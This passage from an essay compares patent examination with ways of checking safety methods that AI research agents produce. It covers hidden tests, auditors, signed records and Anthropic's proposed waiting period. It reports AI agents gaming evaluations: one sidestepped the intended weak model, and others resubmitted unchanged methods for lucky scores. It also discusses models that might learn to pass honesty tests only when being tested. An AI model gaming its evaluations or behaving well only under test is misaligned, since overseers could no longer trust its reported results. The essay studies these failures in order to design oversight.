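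Jewett told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own, R&D World reports. At some point in the project, people gave GPT-5 access to the preprint describing his work, but this may not fully explain the resemblance. GPT-5 had proposed the cost-saving change of ingredient that turned out to be central to the benchmark before it had the preprint or access to the internet.

This makes it unlikely that the model copied that one idea from the preprint, although related work could have been in its training data. The idea still wasn't new, because Jewett's laboratory had it first, and independent rediscovery doesn't count as novelty in patent law or in science. The complete recipe did differ from Jewett's, since it was cheaper, and a patent claim limited to the exact mixture might well have been new.

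An examiner would then ask whether a skilled person starting from Jewett's recipe would have reached the new one. American courts usually treat finding the best amounts of known ingredients by routine testing as obvious, unless the result is surprising. Some improvement was to be expected after 36,000 experiments, which makes the 40% saving less surprising than it sounds. The size of the experiment is much better evidence that the result holds than that it is inventive. The robots made the proteins and measured the output, so nobody has to rely on a prediction.

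Credit is harder to divide. In its announcement, OpenAI said GPT-5 had "designed", "identified" and "proposed" nearly everything. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's chief operating officer, told R&D World that people had improved the quality of the ingredients, decided when the model should see the preprint, and made judgments that the model could not. Some of that might count as contributing to the recipe, but deciding when to show the model the preprint probably wouldn't.

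Nobody applied for a patent in the GPT-5 case, so no patent office had to settle the question. In the earlier case of halicin, an antibiotic discovered in 2020, MIT researchers used a neural network to screen more than 100 million compounds, and the resulting patents name human scientists as the inventors. Halicin was already known as a possible diabetes drug, so the researchers had found a new use for it. They had set out to find an antibiotic, and they showed in the laboratory that halicin kills bacteria. An inventorship dispute in the GPT-5 case would have depended on whether the model proposed one ingredient before the preprint appeared, which a timestamped log of its first proposal would have shown.

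## Which patent procedures could help oversee AI research

AI systems also do alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as people intend, and developers may use the results to train their next models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Each agent proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. On a test the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method for each behaviour also did better than no training. The gains carried over to larger models.

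Suppose a laboratory's AI system reports a method of this kind, which cuts a small model's rate of lying on a public test from 40% to 10%. The laboratory wants to use the method on its next large model. Although no patent is involved, the laboratory faces the same problem as a patent examiner, because it must vouch for something it has not reproduced and may not fully understand.

The table lists patent procedures that might help. "Inference" marks a step drawn from patent practice and not from a published proposal.

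| Patent procedure | Counterpart for the safety method | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling description | A write-up, fixed before the result, that others can follow | Published practice |
| Deposit | A fingerprint of the model, filed with an auditor | Published proposal |
| Deposit | An auditor's access to the model from before and after training | Inference |
| Live test | Tests hidden from the AI researcher | Published practice |
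| Live test | An outside repeat whenever much depends on the result | Inference |
| Narrowed claims | Claims fixed before anyone checks them | Published proposal |
| Narrowed claims | Use of the method only where someone has shown it works | Inference |
| Signed declaration | A record of human and AI decisions, with a person responsible | Published proposal |
| Opposition | Rewards for people who test other people's results | Published proposal |
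| More scrutiny for patents that matter | More human attention for doubtful results | Published proposal |
| More scrutiny for patents that matter | More review when a laboratory is about to rely on a result | Inference |

### Descriptions and deposits

An enabling description is useful partly because the applicant cannot change it after the filing date. Ebara could not save its waste patent with an example it supplied years later. Chen and colleagues held their agents to a similar rule. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper on the method, its data and its settings, and the system froze the paper before there were any results. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper omitted a detail a reader would need to repeat the run.

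AI research suits this check better than most inventions because the experiment is a program. Another laboratory could repeat half an hour of training on one chip for a few dollars. Repeating an experiment on a frontier model would cost far more, and only a few companies could do it. The monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed gaps for the same reasons they did.

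A deposit works when the collection is independent of the applicant and lets other people have samples. Code is easy to share, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues released theirs for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a related study from April 2026. Sharing a frontier model is harder because anyone with a copy could misuse it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a hash of each new version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's numbers, and it changes if any of them change.

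The hash would show which version of the model existed on which date, but an auditor couldn't use it to test whether the model is honest. To check the safety method, the auditor would need access to the model from before and after the training, to put new questions to both versions. Two copies are cheap to store but expensive to guard, because each place that holds a frontier model is another place it could be stolen from.

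### Testing the method

Patent offices ask for a working model when a claim looks impossible. A claim that an AI system's rate of lying fell from 40% to 10% looks possible, so this rule would not lead to a test. It makes more sense to require an outside test when a lot depends on whether the claim is true, especially since small tests take little effort.

An AI that does research must not be able to see or influence the test of its work. Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weaker model and told the strong one to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those,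 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Luck can inflate a winning score even when nobody cheats. Chen and colleagues picked each winner from roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of about two points, the best score would on average be about five points too high. Testing the winner afresh removes that bias. In the main experiments, the fresh test was an audit in which an AI system questioned the trained model over several turns. Models trained with the winning methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

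King points out that nature does not try to deceive the scientist. A trained model might do something close to deception if the training method taught it to recognise honesty tests and behave well only in them. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made a model more aware that it was being tested.

No test covers everything a model might do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that no algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently general system, whether it has a given alignment property on all inputs. This is a worst-case result, and checking a particular property of a simpler system may still be feasible. In practice, testers take samples. When a model tells no lies in a set of independent tests, the upper limit on its true rate of lying, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number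 of tests. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 lies in a million similar conversations.

### Cutting the claim back

Amgen lost its broad claims because it had shown how to make 26 antibodies but claimed perhaps millions. A broad claim based on Wen and colleagues' results would have faced a similar objection. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance each method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% in five more days, on small models and chat tasks, but their best method did less well elsewhere.

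| Where the researchers tried the agents' best method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Chat tasks, small models | 97% |
| Mathematics, small models | 94% |
| Coding, small models | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training | No statistically significant improvement |

Anthropic reported the failure and thought the cause might be its simple scoring method and having tried only one idea. A patent examiner would still have refused a claim to "a method of training strong models".

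For the safety method, the claim "makes models safer" might be narrowed to "reduces lying on these tests, in models with two to nine billion parameters, without a significant loss on three tests of ability". Patent applicants accept such narrowing because they would otherwise get no patent. Researchers can get attention for the broad claim anyway, so the narrower one would need to be enforced. A laboratory could, for instance, allow the method on a larger model only after someone had shown that it works at that size. That would mean paying for bigger experiments and sometimes delaying a method that would have helped.

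A claim's wording has to stay fixed while people check it. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose freezing the list of claims before any software tests them, so that an AI system cannot swap a claim for an easier one. Their software also splits ambiguous claims into separate readings. When they gave it the claim that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37, it reported that the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, because the true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679.

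"Safer" is much more ambiguous than the number 0.37. It could mean that an AI system lies less, gives fewer dangerous instructions or is less willing to resist correction, and a method might improve one of these while worsening another. Before the tests begin, someone has to decide which of these the laboratory is claiming. Eigner and colleagues have run their mathematical software on only two claims and have not measured how often the full process catches an error.

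### Who signs

An inventor's declaration is credible because a false one can be a crime and a rival can demand the inventor's notebooks in court. Records of an AI agent's work are far more complete than most chemists' notebooks, but people outside the company running the agent usually can't demand them.

Eigner and colleagues would turn such records into a short report that lists the exchanges that changed the direction of the work, quotes the human's words exactly, and describes what the person and the AI system each contributed. A person would state the claims at the start, choose between possible readings, rule on any mismatch between a claim and its test, and accept or reject the final verdicts. Eigner and colleagues refuse to compute an overall "AI share" because a correction to an idea and a thousand lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

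One person could not honestly vouch for everything, because reading the records of all 1,601 attempts at half an hour each would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Chen and colleagues had AI monitors search the records instead. The person who signs for the safety method could reasonably vouch for the claim, the choice of tests and the decision to use the method, and say which other checks AI systems had made.

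The signature would add little without a penalty. Anthropic has proposed a framework for AI law that includes civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Who objects

Hitachi Zosen Inova challenged Ebara's patent because the patent threatened its business. A published safety method poses no such threat, so other researchers may have the skill to break it but no reason to spend a month trying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that outside audits should earn at least as much reward as discoveries, and that a safety result should remain provisional until it has survived hostile testing.

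A bounty is one way to pay for attempts to break a method. Suppose a serious attempt costs $18,000, which is what Wen and colleagues' agents spent finding their method, and that one method in ten has a flaw it would expose. Challengers would need a $180,000 bounty to break even on average. Paying $18,000 for every attempt costs the funder the same on average and spares challengers the risk, but it pays people who don't look very hard.

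A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Anthropic's framework includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which is meant to prevent this "evaluator shopping."

### When to look harder

A weakness in Mark Lemley's case for light examination is that patent offices can't easily tell early which patents will matter. A laboratory is better placed because it knows when it is about to put a method into a model. It could leave most of the 1,601 methods unchecked and fully replicate the ten winners, about 0.6% of the total.

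Eigner and colleagues suggest having people review claims where the wording was ambiguous, the tools disagreed or a check failed. This is sensible, but they warn that a claim that every tool misread in the same way will show none of these signs. The choice of what to review should therefore also depend on the stakes. If the laboratory wants to cite the safety method as a reason to relax another safeguard, it should have outsiders repeat the work even if every check has passed.

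### A false result can outlive its correction

When an office revokes a patent, competitors can use the invention again, but by the time a safety method turns out not to work, a laboratory may already have released a model that depends on it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this the main difference between alignment and other sciences. Researchers in most fields correct mistakes by building on a result and seeing it fail, whereas in alignment that failure could be a dangerous model in use.

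The error could also spread to later models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. If AI systems routinely help align their successors, each safety assessment depends partly on the one before. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

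A laboratory that finds its model still lies can withdraw it, go back to a saved copy and train it again. This is a decent remedy for milder failures, but it doesn't work if the model has already done serious harm or if the laboratory has used the model's work to build the next one.

Ebara's rival could at least read the patent, but a safety method that a laboratory uses without publishing may have no readers outside the company. The best available substitutes for rivals are embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same access as employees. They can see things that rivals can't, though they don't stand to gain from winning as a rival would.

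Penalties also have less effect on a model. An inventor who fakes data fears prison, but nobody has shown that the prospect of retraining deters a model in the same way. Legal responsibility therefore has to fall on the developer and the person who signs, which at least gives them a reason to check what the model did.

### Learning what passes

Patent attorneys learn what examiners accept, and a model can learn this about its reviewers much more thoroughly through training. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors that remain then tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

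Suppose a body of AI research contains 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. They find 55 errors and miss 45. The developer then trains the model on their verdicts, which removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 15 errors, a drop of nearly three quarters, but they still miss about 40, a drop of only a tenth.

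Having another AI system review the work helps somewhat. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that a group of AI reviewers caught many bugs in machine-made algorithms and reduced exaggerated claims, but could not guarantee that the proofs had no gaps.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. A laboratory would then know what share of errors its reviewers catch. The USPTO doesn't know this about its examiners, even though it conducts quality reviews. The measured share might be too high, because people would tend to plant the kinds of errors that people think of.

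Having many favourable papers doesn't solve this either. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, the chance is one in ten. AI systems doing the research are likely to share assumptions if they share training data and weights, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate how strongly this correlates their errors.

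### Research that has no test

Measuring how often a model lies is easy compared with much of alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of work: improving a number, ordinary science that people check with experiments or proofs, and conceptual work that they can check only by thinking about it. The safety method belongs to the first two. An argument that honesty on today's tests predicts honesty in a far more capable model is closer to the third, and the procedures borrowed from patents do little to help people check it.

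Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Patent law deals almost entirely with judging the work itself. For conceptual work, a laboratory may have to rely more on judging the process. It could study how an AI researcher behaves on problems with known answers, and look for signs that its good work carries over to problems without known answers.

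He is fairly hopeful about this because he thinks laboratories could first automate the research they can test, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this step is necessary, but object that if nobody can mark a task, nobody can confirm that good performance carries over to it. As a partial solution, they suggest testing methods of supervision on problems that experts can mark and non-experts can't. The disagreement is mostly about how far results on these problems will carry over to tasks that nobody can mark.

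A reader's reply on LessWrong to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that market revenue eventually shows whether a model is capable, but we have only fallible human judgement to tell whether it is aligned. If that is right, research that makes models more capable may always be easier to automate than research that makes them safe.

### Would peer review or drug approval work better?

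One clear advantage of scientific peer review over patent examination is that a real specialist, rather than an imagined skilled person, judges the paper. A good reviewer of the safety method would ask whether a simpler method works as well and whether the model had merely learned to say "I don't know". She could also say that the result is unimportant, which is not a ground for refusing a patent.

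But she probably wouldn't rerun the training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that independent replications are uncommon in AI and that researchers have little incentive to break published results. Volume is also a growing problem. Eigner and colleagues report that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026, with formal versions for only about 42% of the main results. Volunteers can't referee that many in a reasonable time.

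Drug regulation is closer to what the safety method needs, because regulators ask for evidence that a product works before anyone may sell it. The company normally has to run controlled trials, in which some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. It sets out in advance what it will measure. The regulator can refuse approval and can act on side effects that appear later.

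A similar trial could test the safety method. The laboratory would first register its measure of lying, then train ten copies of a model with the method and ten without, and have outsiders question all 20 without knowing which were which. This would guard against lucky scores and against changes to the claim after seeing the results. It would require 20 training runs, which is easy for a small model but infeasible for the largest.

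The drug comparison weakens after the trial. A pill sold next year contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial and goes to similar patients, but the laboratory's next model will be different and probably more capable, so a trial of this year's model is only indirect evidence about the next one. Drug companies can also test on people who have the disease, whereas nobody can responsibly test a possibly dangerous model by putting it in charge of something important.

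Drug approval and patent examination also have different defaults. A company can't sell a drug until it has proved its case, but an examiner must grant a patent unless they find a reason to refuse it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposal for US government testing of frontier models before release that resembles the patent rule. The evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. As the institute points out, such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the evaluator has the staff to keep up.

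### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something closer to the drug model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a wider effort to pace the technology. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release.

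Embedded evaluators and an agency that can stop training would answer some of the objections to the patent comparison. The evaluators, whom Amodei models on bank supervisors, could read internal findings such as the safety method, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The agency could act before a false result shapes a model.

It might also create a new temptation to overstate results. Parekh reports that Amodei wants to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching progress on safety. A laboratory near such a level would need evidence of that progress, and a report that its new method cuts lying by three quarters would be worth a lot of money. The laboratory would then have the same motive to exaggerate as a patent applicant, so the outside testing would matter even more.

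The speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days for now (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). He says the company may lengthen the waiting period.

Critics mostly object that the proposal does too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the proposal a step in the right direction but thinks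 that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

These criticisms are about the wait as a way of slowing work down, but 14 days is more useful for checking than it sounds. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on each behaviour for at most 48 hours, and their experiments on the largest open models took a week. An outside team with access could repeat tests of that size within 14 days. It could do little to check for failures that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, because Chen and colleagues expect that to need many long runs. It would also have little time to argue with the developer about what the results mean, whereas the EPO allows nine months just to file an opposition.

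The wait does not guarantee that anyone will check anything. annawang's version ties the wait to safety testing and an auditor, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Anthropic's version restricts only research that makes future models more capable. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), safety and security work can use the new model from the first day. That is reasonable, since a stronger model may be better at finding flaws. But the new model could then propose the method for reducing lies, and the laboratory could come to rely on that method before anyone has finished testing whether the model gives truthful answers.
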